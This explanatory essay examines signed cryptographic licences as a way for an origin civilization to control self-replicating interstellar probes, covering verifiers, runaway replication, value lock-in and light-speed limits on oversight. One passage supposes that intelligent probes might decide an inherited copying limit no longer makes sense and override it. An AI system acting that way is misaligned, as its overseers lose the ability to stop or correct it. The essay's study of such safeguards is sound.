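# Signed replication licences for self-replicating probes: origin control, value lock-in and the death of the origin

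## What is a signed replication licence, and what does it let the signer do?

A signed replication licence is a digital permission that a self-replicating space probe must hold before it builds a copy of itself. The civilization that launched the first probes (the origin) keeps the secret number that produces valid licences. Every probe carries a device that checks for a valid licence, and does not copy itself without one. The licence is meant to prevent runaway replication, which is copying that continues beyond what anyone intended or can stop. It also gives somebody at the origin a say over every later copy, however far away it is.

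A brief search of preprints and the open web found no study devoted to signed replication licences. Most of their parts have been studied in astronautics and nanotechnology, but any account of how those parts would fit together is a reconstruction rather than a summary of an existing design.

### The probe

The mathematician John von Neumann developed the theory of machines that build machines like themselves, and Arthur Burks published his model in 1966, after von Neumann's death. A self-replicating probe would fly to another star, mine material there, build copies of itself and send them on. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a concept design, the craft would have to land on a celestial body, harvest material, make its own systems from that material, generate power, take off again and navigate. Nobody has built one, and Marinko (2026) examines the problems from an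 industrial engineering perspective in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*.

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, argues that such a probe would consist of several machines, including exploring robots, a slow assembler that refines raw material into components, and a large factory that the assembler builds on site. Only the robots and the assembler travel. Assuming that probes travel at one per cent of the speed of light and launch their offspring 1,000 years after arriving, Barlow finds that they could explore the whole Galaxy in about ten million years. For the probe's mass, he borrows a figure of about ten billion kilograms, including fuel, from a 1980 design, while Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, uses a nominal 10-kilogram seed probe that replicates only in part.

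Self-replicating probes are attractive because the origin pays for only a few, and those build the rest. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that this makes them a rational choice whether a civilization wants knowledge or early warning of rivals. Critics fear this same ability to multiply without further help from home.

### The signature and the verifier

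A digital signature is a way of proving that a particular key-holder approved a particular message. For a replication licence it would work like this:

1. Before launch, the origin generates two linked numbers. One is the signing key, which stays secret. The other is the public key, which goes into every probe. Computing the public key from the signing key is easy, and nobody should have a practical way of going in the other direction.
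2. To issue a licence, the key-holders (the people, institutions or machines able to use the signing key) write out its terms as an ordinary message. They then run the message and the signing key through a fixed calculation. The result is the signature, a short string of digits that travels with the message.
3. The probe's verifier, the part that checks a licence before copying starts, runs a second calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching signing key and nobody has altered the message since.
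4. If the check fails, the verifier refuses and the copying machinery stays off. Changing "2 copies" to "9 copies" is enough to make it fail.

The probe holds nothing secret. Someone who captures one and takes it apart finds the public key, which can be used to check licences but not to make them. If the scheme used a shared password instead, every probe would carry what is needed to forge a licence.

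A signature proves who approved the terms, but the verifier needs other equipment to check whether the probe is meeting them. The examples below are illustrative.

| Term of the licence | Example | What the verifier needs besides the public key |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Probe 311 may build two copies | A record of licences already used |
| Place | Copying only at one named star | A position fix from the navigation system |
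| Design | The copy must follow an approved blueprint | A way to compare the blueprint in memory with the approved one |
| Expiry date | No copying after a set year | A reliable clock |
| Payload | The copy must carry, or must not carry, certain software, archives or living cargo | Inspection of what is aboard |

A limit on the number of copies is hard to enforce because the licence is data and can itself be copied. If a licence permitted "two copies" without naming a probe, each new probe could present the same licence and build two of its own. The licence therefore has to name one particular probe and carry a serial number, and the verifier has to remember which serial numbers it has accepted. Payload terms are easier to check for software than for physical cargo. A verifier can compare software with an approved version digit by digit, but to check cargo it has to rely on sensors that may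 be wrong.

The licence must require every copy to contain a working verifier and the origin's public key, because otherwise the origin's control ends after a single generation.

Everything that follows assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that verifiers work. A replicator that can rebuild itself without a verifier escapes the scheme.

### Three ways of issuing a licence

The strictest arrangement requires a separate request for each copy. A probe reports what it has found and what it proposes to build, then waits while the key-holders judge the request on its facts. Every copy is therefore delayed by a round trip at light speed.

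With a broadcast licence, the origin signs and transmits permissions without waiting for probes to request them. It does not know which probes are listening or what they have found, so the terms have to be general. A licence might allow any probe of an approved design within a given region to build two copies before a given year. The origin can still stop the process by ceasing to transmit, but licences already sent remain valid until they expire.

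A pre-issued licence avoids the wait because the key-holders sign it before launch and the probe carries it. They choose its terms based on what they know at launch, and they cannot take it back. A programme could mix the three, for example by giving each probe licences for its first two copies and requiring it to request any more.

### Earlier schemes for holding replicators back

The closest idea to the licence in nanotechnology is the broadcast architecture, in which a central computer transmits instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor carries out a step as the instruction arrives and never holds the plan. Living cells and most replicator designs carry a full set of plans on board, but Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that this isn't logically necessary. They credit Laing and Holland with anticipating parts of the broadcast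 architecture, and call it "inherently safe" because a constructor that loses the signal can do nothing by itself. Sitaker (2016), in a set of personal notes titled *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, compares the central transmitter to a machine with an emergency stop button.

A licensed probe gives up part of that safety because it has to carry the plans for copying itself. Sending instructions for building a factory step by step across light years would be hopelessly slow whenever a step depended on the result of the last. A check stops the probe from using the plans without a licence. Sitaker's notes describe a closer match to this arrangement, a final assembly step that only a human can perform, such as fitting a fuse in each finished robot. A licence works like that fuse, but it can be sent by radio.

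The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, turned such ideas into recommendations. Its guidelines grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the drafters settled the text during 1999–2000. Jacobstein describes the workshop in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*. Freitas and Merkle, who both took part, set out the guidelines' design rules. Under these rules, developers should consider making devices that need broadcast transmissions to replicate, and programming termination dates into them. Replicating systems should leave audit trails. Devices should encrypt their blueprints, so that any copying error turns the blueprint into noise, and use encrypted instructions to discourage piracy.

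These rules come close to a licence, but encryption hides a plan from outsiders, whereas a signature shows that the plan was approved. A replicator has to decrypt an encrypted plan to use it, so every copy of a self-contained machine carries the secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can read the plan and encrypt a new one. A signed plan can be public, because outsiders who read it still lack the signer's approval. A later version of the guidelines takes the position that molecular manufacturing can do without self-replication, but a programme whose whole economy depends on self-copying probes cannot.

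The origin can also control replication by withholding a material instead of a message. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) describes replicators for the Moon that need sodium and chlorine from Earth, because both are scarce in lunar rock. If Earth stops the shipments, the machines can no longer make magnets, silicone plastics and several other necessities, so they stop replicating. The paper notes that this method would fail on Mars. Nobody could supply salt to another star either, but the origin can withhold a licence at that distance. However, a fault in the verifier might let a probe copy itself without a licence, whereas no software fault could supply missing chlorine.

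Barlow's directed probes are the closest published scheme to a signed replication licence. The origin sends probes to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light years. These "Level 1" colonies (machines, with no human population implied) launch probes to Level 2, and so on outward. Each colony reports to the colony that launched it and receives revised instructions in return, so direction ultimately comes from Earth. Every 100 years, the Level 1 colonies would ask Earth "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would mothball the project and pass an order outward to build no more probes. Barlow also suggests limits, deeply embedded in the software, on the number of probes a factory may make or on the number of generations.

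Barlow's scheme differs from a licence in two ways. First, when he sets out the scheme, he does not specify how a colony would tell a genuine instruction from a corrupted or hostile one, although he does warn that accepting updates exposes the colonies to mutations and computer viruses. Second, beyond Level 1 his colonies carry on until a stop order reaches them, so a branch of the expansion keeps copying if the order is lost, whereas under a licence rule a lost message leaves the branch idle. Ivliev, writing fourteen years later, assumes that the launching civilization "retains termination authority on each node". A licence is one way to implement that authority, provided it applies to new copies and not to existing machines.

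### Why a licence is not a counter

Barlow's limit on generations is a simpler kind of safeguard, a replication counter. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, describes a hardware version modelled on telomeres, the end-caps of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. The machine's memory has a tail of blank memory cells, and the machine physically removes one before each round of copying. Its offspring inherit the shortened tail, and copying stops when no blank cells are left.

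If each machine makes r offspring per generation, the population after i generations is (1 + r)^i. With two offspring per machine, 13 generations give 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines, close to Ellery's target of 1.5 million for the Moon. For colonizing the Galaxy, he proposes 24 generations and puts the total at 424 billion machines, which matches the sum of the formula's values over all the generations.

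A generation counter set high enough for Barlow's probes to cross the Galaxy would put no useful cap on their number, a difficulty that neither paper discusses. His probes travel at most 100 light years per generation, so 24 generations would carry them no more than 2,400 light years from home, in a galaxy 100,000 light years across. He needs about 1,000 generations. At two offspring per generation, a counter set to 1,000 permits 3^1000 machines, a number with 478 digits, while the Galaxy has roughly 400 billion stars. Something else has to limit the number of probes. Barlow's plan relies on coordination between neighbouring colonies, while a licence rule would need terms that specify a place and a number together.

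The more important difference between a counter and a licence is when someone decides the limit. Designers fix a counter at launch, and it needs no contact with home, but nobody can tighten or relax it afterwards. The signer can withhold a licence later, in response to what the first thousand probes discover or to a change of government at the origin. A probe that leaves with ten pre-issued licences is under much the same limit as one with a counter set to ten, although a fault that might reset the counter cannot produce an eleventh valid signature.

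### What the signer can do

The licence gives its signer three powers because the signer can withhold it. The simplest is refusal, since a probe cannot make a copy without a signature. The signer can refuse one probe, a region or the entire frontier, which is the outer edge of the settled region, where probes make new copies.

The signer can also delay a licence instead of refusing it, and a late licence can matter as much as a missing one. A probe that waits a thousand years for an answer may find that probes from elsewhere have already taken the neighbouring stars. The signer can get this result by answering slowly, without having to defend a refusal.

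The third power is to attach conditions. It is the broadest because it lets the signer decide what a copy is, not just whether and when it is made. Any working scheme already uses this power when it requires each copy to carry the verifier. The signer could use the same mathematics to require each copy to carry a particular constitution, a religion's scriptures or a ban on certain kinds of mind, and the verifier would enforce any terms it could check.

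### Lock-in and value lock-in

Conditions that pass from copy to copy could last for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines whether advanced artificial intelligence could keep institutions stable for millions of years, provides a term for such cases. It defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if an extremely well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain about it before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples. Another is independent groups that send waves of colonists in different directions until coordination among them becomes permanently impossible, so lock-in does not require anyone to be in charge.

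Global value lock-in concerns them most. Before it happens, powerful actors might still adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. To count as lock-in, this must last for millions of years, though not necessarily forever, and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. The term covers both a rash decision and the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time, so lock-in is not bad by definition.

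Finnveden and colleagues contrast this with Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of a civilization's future have become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition depends on who is able to change what, so the two definitions can give different answers about a licence. Suppose the key-holders could rewrite the terms tomorrow, but their predecessors chose or built these key-holders so that they never would. One could argue that nothing is locked in under Ord's definition, because the key-holders can still change the terms, but under the probabilistic definition lock-in has already happened. Finnveden and colleagues also allow for values that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and a licence rule with working verifiers and live key-holders could be stable in this way.

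## What danger does the signature remove that simpler safeguards do not?

Giving key-holders a say over every later copy is hard to justify unless the licence prevents a danger that simpler safeguards would not. Error-correcting codes, automatic checks on new copies and limits on the number of generations all guard against runaway replication without requiring anyone at the origin to stay in charge.

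### The fear and the first replies

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that advanced civilizations would explore the Galaxy with self-replicating probes, and took the absence of such probes here as evidence that no such civilization exists. Three years later, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a prudent civilization would never build them. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011), Sagan and Newman feared that a mutation might turn the probes against their makers' home world or remove any limit on their reproduction. The probes would then convert all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes.

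In his 2025 paper, Ellery describes this fear as growth to about 10^47 probes within 150 generations, after which the probes would cannibalize each other. That is slightly faster than doubling every generation. Such a population could never exist, because even at ten kilograms each the probes would outweigh all the stars in the Galaxy more than a million times over. They would run out of matter first, which is the outcome Sagan and Newman feared.

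This worry was in print by March 1982, when *Physics Today* published letters responding to Tipler. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, some correspondents warned that space radiation might alter the machines' programs and so change their objectives. One remarked that humans were already a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a taste for exploration that had invaded the Earth.

A single altered probe could be enough, even if nobody intends the outcome, because its offspring inherit the alteration. Freitas and Merkle point out that natural selection requires inherited differences in reproduction or survival, and that replicators without variation cannot evolve. Suppose normal probes each make two copies per generation, while an altered probe and its descendants each make three. By the formula in the previous section, the altered probe has about 315 times as many descendants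 as a normal one after 20 generations.

Tipler had conceded the danger of mutation in the paper that Sagan and Newman attacked, but he argued that machines, unlike organisms, have designers with foresight, who can build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Wiley restates this as the claim that any altered copy could be stillborn, and suggests that "a simple checksum might suffice". A checksum is a short number computed from a longer message. If the message changes by accident, the number no longer matches, and the machine can stop.

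Wiley also argues that copying offers relatively few chances for a mistake. Placing one probe at each star involves about 100 billion copying events, give or take a factor of ten. A human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. He concludes that even without engineering, the risk of cancer in a Galaxy-wide programme should be about one hundred-thousandth of the risk in one person.

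This comparison is weak. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject it because a probe probably contains complex software and many parts comparable to cells. If each probe had 100,000 such parts, Wiley's advantage would disappear. The stakes also differ, because a cancer kills only one person.

Nicholson and Forgan nevertheless agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilization from building probes. Whether it would stop all of them is the right test for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of extraterrestrials when they have had ample time to spread, because a single incautious civilization could fill the Galaxy. But a civilization planning its own probes has to ask how likely its programme is to go wrong and how much each safeguard would help.

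### What an independent check is worth

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on checking. Suppose that one copy in a trillion contains an error that would start a runaway, and that errors strike independently. The chance of at least one such error in 100 billion copies is

1 − (1 − 10^−12)^(10^11) ≈ 1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 9.5%.

With 400 billion copies, one for each star in the larger earlier count, it rises to about 33 per cent. Even an error rate that is very low by engineering standards is therefore not enough on its own.

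Adding a check that inspects every new copy and misses one dangerous error in a million lowers the rate of undetected errors to one in 10^18, and the chance of a runaway anywhere in 100 billion copies to about one in ten million. A simple checksum can do this. With 20 bits, it misses about one random change in a million, and each extra bit halves that rate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous errors and failures of the check are independent. If one dangerous error in a thousand also disables the check, perhaps because the same burst of radiation causes the error and damages the check, the chance of a runaway is about one in 10,000, a thousand times higher. A longer checksum would not reduce that chance. Designers would do better to keep the check on separate hardware, with its own memory and power supply.

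Error-correcting codes store extra digits computed from the data, so that a machine can work out which digits have changed and restore them. In his 2025 paper, Ellery relies on several layers of these codes to prevent mutation, along with a limit on the number of generations. He considers the forecast of 10^47 probes unwarranted because extinctions in biology show that self-replication can end.

The limit on generations is the weaker of the two. When Ellery studied biological counting in 2022, he found counting mechanisms "vulnerable to cancerous runaway". He modelled his counter on the caps at the ends of chromosomes, which the enzyme telomerase rebuilds in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and also in cancers. If a probe programme that needs about 1,000 generations to cross the Galaxy used short counters, it would need some way to renew them, and a fault or an intruder might trigger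 the renewal. A licence is in effect a renewal that the probe cannot perform for itself. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial that introduced the study, accepts that a counter is not enough and calls for multiple layers of protection that "have yet to be explored".

Wiley would rather rely on the probe's intelligence. He argues that a probe at least as clever as a human being should easily recognize that one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. Anyone who cannot imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer as they explore the Galaxy, he says, should not expect it of probes either. Ellery and Eiben would instead limit the intelligence of their lunar machines. They would fix the connections in the machines' neural networks before use, so that the machines cannot learn in service, and give them radios that only receive, so that they cannot pool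 their computing power.

Wiley's test supports his case less than he supposes, because brilliant and wise people might decide, for reasons that seem good to them, that an old limit on copying no longer makes sense. He also lists three ways a cancer could start and sets aside the first, a malevolent civilization releasing one on purpose, because neither side of the debate had it in mind. But a licence designer has to consider deliberate changes, whether by a hostile civilization, a settlement or a clever probe. A checksum is useless against any of these, since whoever rewrites the blueprint can compute a new checksum to match, whereas producing a new signature requires the signing key.

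### Errors that leave the blueprint intact

Codes and signatures both protect information, but a probe's hardware can also go wrong. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, models what happens when slightly inaccurate machines build the next generation. He borrows the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes make proteins and are themselves partly protein, so a faulty ribosome can help make worse ones. In the model, quality falls with each generation until the system collapses, unless the machines are accurate enough for the error rate to settle at a stable level.

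In Kowald's model, a probe's working condition after n generations is S(n) = q^n, where q is the fraction of function that survives each round of copying. The time to build a copy is T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d), where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition at which building becomes impossible. He assumes that each round of copying loses 5 per cent of function, that building stops at 10 per cent, and that the first generation takes 500 years. By the fortieth generation, building a copy takes about 15,000 years. With stars 5 light years apart and probes flying at one per cent of the speed of light, the expansion covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years but takes another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. Copying breaks down after 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light years.

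Kowald calls this a toy model and accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the collapse, but he argues that nobody would want to. Greater accuracy takes more time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. That assumption fits a modest survey better than a programme whose founders care what happens across the Galaxy, since they would have a reason to spend the extra time and equipment on accuracy.

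Ellery replies in his 2025 paper that error-correcting codes remove the danger of such a collapse. The codes aren't enough on their own, because the errors Kowald describes build up without changing any bits in the probe's computers. Ellery also suggests precise measurement and calibration in every generation, which does address the problem.

Hardware faults mostly work against runaway replication, since a probe with worse tools copies itself more slowly and eventually not at all. A worn verifier that accepts everything is an exception, because it removes the delay of waiting for a licence. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix about "physical mutation", in which a faulty robot arm builds arms with the same fault although the blueprint has not changed. If a verifier's fault spread this way, probes with the fault would copy without waiting for licences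 and would soon outnumber the others. Designers therefore have to ensure that a broken verifier leaves the copying machinery off, and they have to test each new verifier physically as well as check its software.

### Small risks at many stars

Like the risk of copying errors, the risk that somebody releases hostile self-replicating machines grows with the size of the expansion. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a galactic civilization would contain hundreds of millions of independent star systems, and that a catastrophe started in any one of them, such as the release of these machines, might destroy the rest. He is certain that such machines are possible, and guesses that they would have a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilization if released. He argues that even if the risk at each star is small, a catastrophe somewhere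 becomes almost certain with enough actors and enough time.

The arithmetic is sound if the risk stays constant. If 100 million settlements each have a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of releasing an unstoppable replicator, the combined chance is one in 10,000 per century. The cumulative chance reaches about 1 per cent after 10,000 years and 63 per cent after a million.

JordanStone assumes only that the risk stays above zero, which is too weak to support his conclusion. Catastrophe is certain only if the risks in successive centuries add up to an infinite total. If the combined risk is 1 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, it never reaches zero, yet the chance of a catastrophe over all future time is only about 2 per cent. The risk per settlement has to fall faster while the number of settlements is growing, but that growth eventually stops because the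 Galaxy has a finite number of stars.

It is unclear whether the risk would fall that fast. JordanStone allows that our descendants might become wise enough to reduce it to zero, or that a well-intentioned superintelligent AI might watch the whole Galaxy and intervene. A commenter on the post expects superintelligent government to arrive before interstellar civilization does, leaving no dangerous actors within the settled region. JordanStone answers that the first interstellar mission might leave before such a government exists. He also concedes in a footnote that a replicator released by one star system may be no threat to the others if defenders have the advantage. He doubts that they would, and describes his doubt as a minority view among the people he has talked to.

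The star systems in JordanStone's argument may also be less independent than he assumes. If every settlement uses the same probe design, much of the uncertainty is about whether that one design is safe. A 10 per cent chance that it contains a fatal flaw remains 10 per cent whether 1,000 settlements use it or a billion. Risks from separate decisions by separate societies do add up, and his argument is strongest for those.

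A licence would reduce some of these dangers. A settlement that depends on licensed machinery could not turn it into an unlimited replicator without defeating the verifier. But licences block only that one route to catastrophe, while JordanStone calls for a system of government that can observe every activity that might lead to one and has the power to stop it.

### Which benefits need a living signer

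The protections differ in what they can stop, and in whether anyone has to hold a signing key after launch.

| Danger | Error-correcting code | One signature on the design at launch | Living signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation or a copying fault alters the blueprint | Repairs it, up to a limit | Detects it, and copying stops | Adds little |
| Somebody without the signing key alters the blueprint | No protection | Detects it, and copying stops | Adds little |
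| The approved design proves to have a flaw | No protection | No protection | Can refuse further copies or approve a corrected design |
| A settlement with approved probes turns dangerous | No protection | No protection | Can refuse it further copies |

After signing the blueprint at launch, the origin could destroy the signing key the same day and the protection would remain. Every verifier would go on checking the blueprint against the signature, and nobody would hold a key they could abuse. A programme with one permanent design does not even need a signature. The verifier could store a long digital fingerprint of the approved blueprint, computed so that nobody can find a different blueprint with the same fingerprint. A signature is necessary only if somebody may want to approve something new later, such as a corrected design or another batch of copies.

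A living signer therefore adds the ability to respond to what people learn after launch. Suppose that probes have reached 1,000 stars when engineers discover that the approved design sometimes mistakes an inhabited moon for raw material. Codes would preserve the flaw, and a signature fixed at launch would certify it in every new copy. A living signer could stop issuing licences for the flawed design and sign a repaired blueprint instead. It could also refuse licences to a settlement that had begun to arm its probes, while still licensing other settlements to copy theirs.

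This benefit may be much larger than the protection against mutation. In the earlier illustration, a good independent check cut the chance of an accidental runaway to one in ten million. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the approved design has a dangerous flaw that only experience will reveal, the flaw is 100,000 times more likely than the accident. Both probabilities are invented, but engineers can reduce the chance of an accident almost as far as they like, while more accurate copying does not reduce the chance of a design flaw. Fear of mutation began the debate, but it is a poor argument for keeping a living signer, and unforeseen flaws and hostile settlements are better ones.

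A verifier can detect a changed blueprint, but somebody has to judge whether a settlement has become dangerous. That person may be mistaken or may simply dislike the settlement's politics, and the verifier would enforce a refusal to license replication in either case. The other benefits of signed licences are available without concentrating power over replication, so any case for accepting that concentration has to rest on the value of being able to refuse later.

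### What no licence prevents

A licence controls new copies, so it does nothing about probes that already exist. Ellery and Eiben describe the same limit in a scheme where one factory builds all the robots. Shutting the factory stops reproduction, but the robots already built keep operating. A probe with no licence could still mine a moon or attack a neighbour.

Kowald notes that a machine able to build telescopes and power stations on site needs only the right blueprints to build a copy of itself. Conversely, a factory that can build a probe can probably build weapons, or a replicator of a different design with no verifier. A rule that applies only to exact copies would cover neither. The verifier would have to approve everything the factory makes, which would give the signer control over all manufacturing, not just reproduction.

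The origin also could not count on catching a runaway later. Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant probes might prey on normal ones and so slow the exploration of the Galaxy. Wiley answers that the predators could fly no faster than their prey and would have to stop to make copies, so they could never overtake probes spreading outward in all directions. The same reasoning applies to police probes chasing a runaway strain. Wiley notes that probes that stayed behind in explored regions would still be exposed to predators. A runaway could therefore do great harm there even if it never caught up with the frontier.

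If the origin approves a bad design, the signature spreads it as reliably as a good one. A living signer can stop further copies after somebody discovers the fault, but only if the key-holders admit it. They might be reluctant to, because they may have approved the design themselves or may benefit from it even if it harms others.

Finally, the rule constrains only machines that contain a verifier. Another civilization has no reason to install one, and a settlement with enough knowledge could design its own replicator without one. The origin cannot stop such probes from replicating by withholding a signature, and they might spread faster than licensed ones because they don't have to wait for permission.

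## How far can the origin's control reach across interstellar distances?

A living signer is useful only if its decisions reach the frontier in time and are based on information that is still true. The speed of light limits both. Suppose, for example, that stars lie 10 light-years apart along a line leading away from the origin, that probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and that building a copy takes no time. Probes that needed no licence would cover 1,000 light-years in 10,000 years, and 50,000 light-years, half the width of the Galaxy, in 500,000 years.

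### Asking before every copy

Now suppose that the origin must answer a request before any probe copies itself. The star at hop k is 10k light-years from home, so a reply arrives 20k years after the request leaves. A line of probes that reaches star n has already waited at n − 1 stars, and its journey takes

100n + 20(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = 100n + 10n(n − 1) years.

For 1,000 light-years (n = 100) that is about 109,000 years, and for 50,000 light-years (n = 5,000) about 250 million.

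Beyond 50 light-years from home, the probes spend more time waiting than flying. At 1,000 light-years, each hop takes 2,100 years, so the frontier advances at less than half a per cent of light speed. Even flying at almost the speed of light would save only about 450,000 of the 250 million years. Longer hops would save more. With hops of 100 light-years, the length Barlow uses, the 50,000 light-years would take about 25 million years. A reply that covered ten generations at once would save about as much, but the signer would approve nine generations without a report from any of them.

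### Signing ahead of the probes

A broadcast licence removes the wait, because light travels ten times as fast as the probes and the origin can time its transmission to arrive when they do. But a licence for a star 50,000 light-years away must leave the origin 50,000 years before a probe uses it. The starlight the signer sees is already 50,000 years old at that point, so the decision rests on information about 100,000 years old by the time it takes effect.

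The signer's information is just as old under the request rule, since a report takes 50,000 years to reach home and the answer takes as long to return. But a request comes from a probe that has surveyed the star, whereas a broadcaster has only telescopes and reports from probes nearer home. In the worked case, the broadcaster has heard from probes no further out than about 41,000 light-years when it sends the licence, and the probes that will use it come some 900 generations after those.

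Mistakes also spread further. Suppose that probes 10,000 light-years out discover a dangerous flaw in their design. The news takes 10,000 years to reach the key-holders, who stop transmitting at once, but licences already sent keep reaching the frontier until it is about 12,200 light-years out. By then the flawed design has spread for another 220 generations. In general, if the frontier moves at a fraction v of light speed, a flaw discovered at distance d spreads to d(1 + v)/(1 − v). At half the speed of light, the flaw in this example would spread to 30,000 light-years. Under the request rule, it would spread for about one more generation, because the warning would reach home before any later request.

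A programme might relay its messages from star to star instead of transmitting them directly. Signatures suit this arrangement because nobody at a relay can alter a licence without invalidating its signature. However, whoever controls a relay can withhold licences, and so block replication at the stars that depend on it.

Licences issued before launch cause no delay, but they leave the origin no control afterwards. The key-holders could, for instance, sign one licence for every star in the Galaxy, each valid only at that star. If each licence took 250 bytes, 400 billion of them would fill 100 terabytes, which a probe could plausibly carry.

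### Where signals stop arriving

Inside the Galaxy, a reply always arrives eventually, but over much larger distances it may never arrive because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limits under the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which a constant dark energy drives the acceleration. As space stretches, light takes longer and longer to travel between groups of galaxies, and the total distance it can cover, measured in today's distances, approaches a limit. A signal sent now can reach only galaxies that are within 16.5 billion light-years today, and the limit is lower for later signals. Every distant galaxy therefore has a date after which no signal sent from here will reach it. For galaxies now about 31 billion light-years away, that date was 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang, long before the Sun formed.

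Ord estimates that some 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. That is less than 5 per cent of those astronomers can observe, and about three more become unreachable each year. A traveller or signal that must return can travel at most 8.2 billion light-years out, a region with around 2 billion galaxies. Gravity holds our galaxy and 54 others together in the Local Group, and in about 150 billion years no signal from it will be able to reach any other group. Until then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies.

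These limits tighten when probes travel more slowly than light. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the maximum distance, 16.6 billion light-years in his calculation, as a budget. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of the budget, and every later message between the new colony and home uses up another R. A colony can exchange n messages with home only if

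R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light-years.

Probes in a fraction 1/(1 + vn)³ of the final settled volume can therefore exchange at least n messages with the origin. A report home takes one message, and a licence request and its reply take two.

| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Volume that can report home | Volume that can also receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
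| 50% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Nearly 100% | 12.5% | 4% |

The table assumes that the frontier never pauses. If every copy had to wait for a reply, the waiting would use up the budget much sooner. For probes flying at half the speed of light in hops of 10 million light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest neighbouring groups of galaxies, the same method gives a limit of about 400 million light-years instead of 8.3 billion. The expansion would fill about one ten-thousandth of the volume it could have reached without waiting.

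The delay matters much less if the probes have to send requests only within a single galaxy. By Ord's figures, setting out for other galaxies 100 million years late puts about 2 per cent of those within reach out of range, so the 250 million years in the worked case would lose roughly 5 per cent. He argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. A patient civilization with no rivals could therefore insist on requests throughout its own galaxy, drop the rule when it left, and still reach most of the galaxies it could have reached without the delay.

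Ord warns that the limits depend on what dark energy is. They roughly hold if w, dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density, stays between −1 and −1/3. If w is higher, the ceiling on signals disappears. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has measured the distances of millions of galaxies, has since found hints that dark energy changes over time. When researchers combine DESI's second data release with other observations, the evidence ranges from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, according to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), below the 5 sigma physicists usually want before claiming a discovery. *ΛCDM* (2025) notes that in an extreme model suggested by the DESI data, the expansion has already stopped accelerating.

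The hints of evolving dark energy could also be misleading. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated universes with constant dark energy and found that one of their 20 imaginary observers would have inferred dark energy values consistent with DESI's. The limits on intergalactic control are therefore provisional, but the delays inside the Galaxy don't depend on the nature of dark energy.

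### The claim that nobody can govern another star

Several writers conclude from such distances that interstellar government is impossible. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a forum post written for Arb Research, states most directly that no government in the solar system could exercise effective long-term control over colonies beyond, at most, the closest handful of stars. The post credits the main argument to an essay by Kevin Kohler, which it calls powerful but not conclusive. It adds that a government could still influence a colony indirectly by choosing settlers who share its values. A commenter objects that if those values could be locked in permanently, the colony might do what its founders wanted without being governed, and the post's author accepts that this would weaken the case for keeping direct control.

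*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes a cultural version of the argument. European powers controlled some of their colonies only by paying for military force across long distances, and those colonies still developed distinct cultures. The paper argues that collective action becomes impossible when messages take longer to arrive than a culture takes to change, and that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not rule beyond the distance light travels in a lifetime. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) grants that political unification looks hopeless without faster-than-light communication, but leaves open whether interstellar institutions might still be possible in principle.

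In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) examines what law, precedent and physics would allow. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory anywhere in space, but it lets them keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private missions. Haqq-Misra finds it unclear how anyone would continuously supervise a mission over interstellar distances. One literal way would be for probes to request permission for every copy. The treaty also protects ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body", although lawyers could dispute whether this covers a probe that another probe built from ore in a distant star system.

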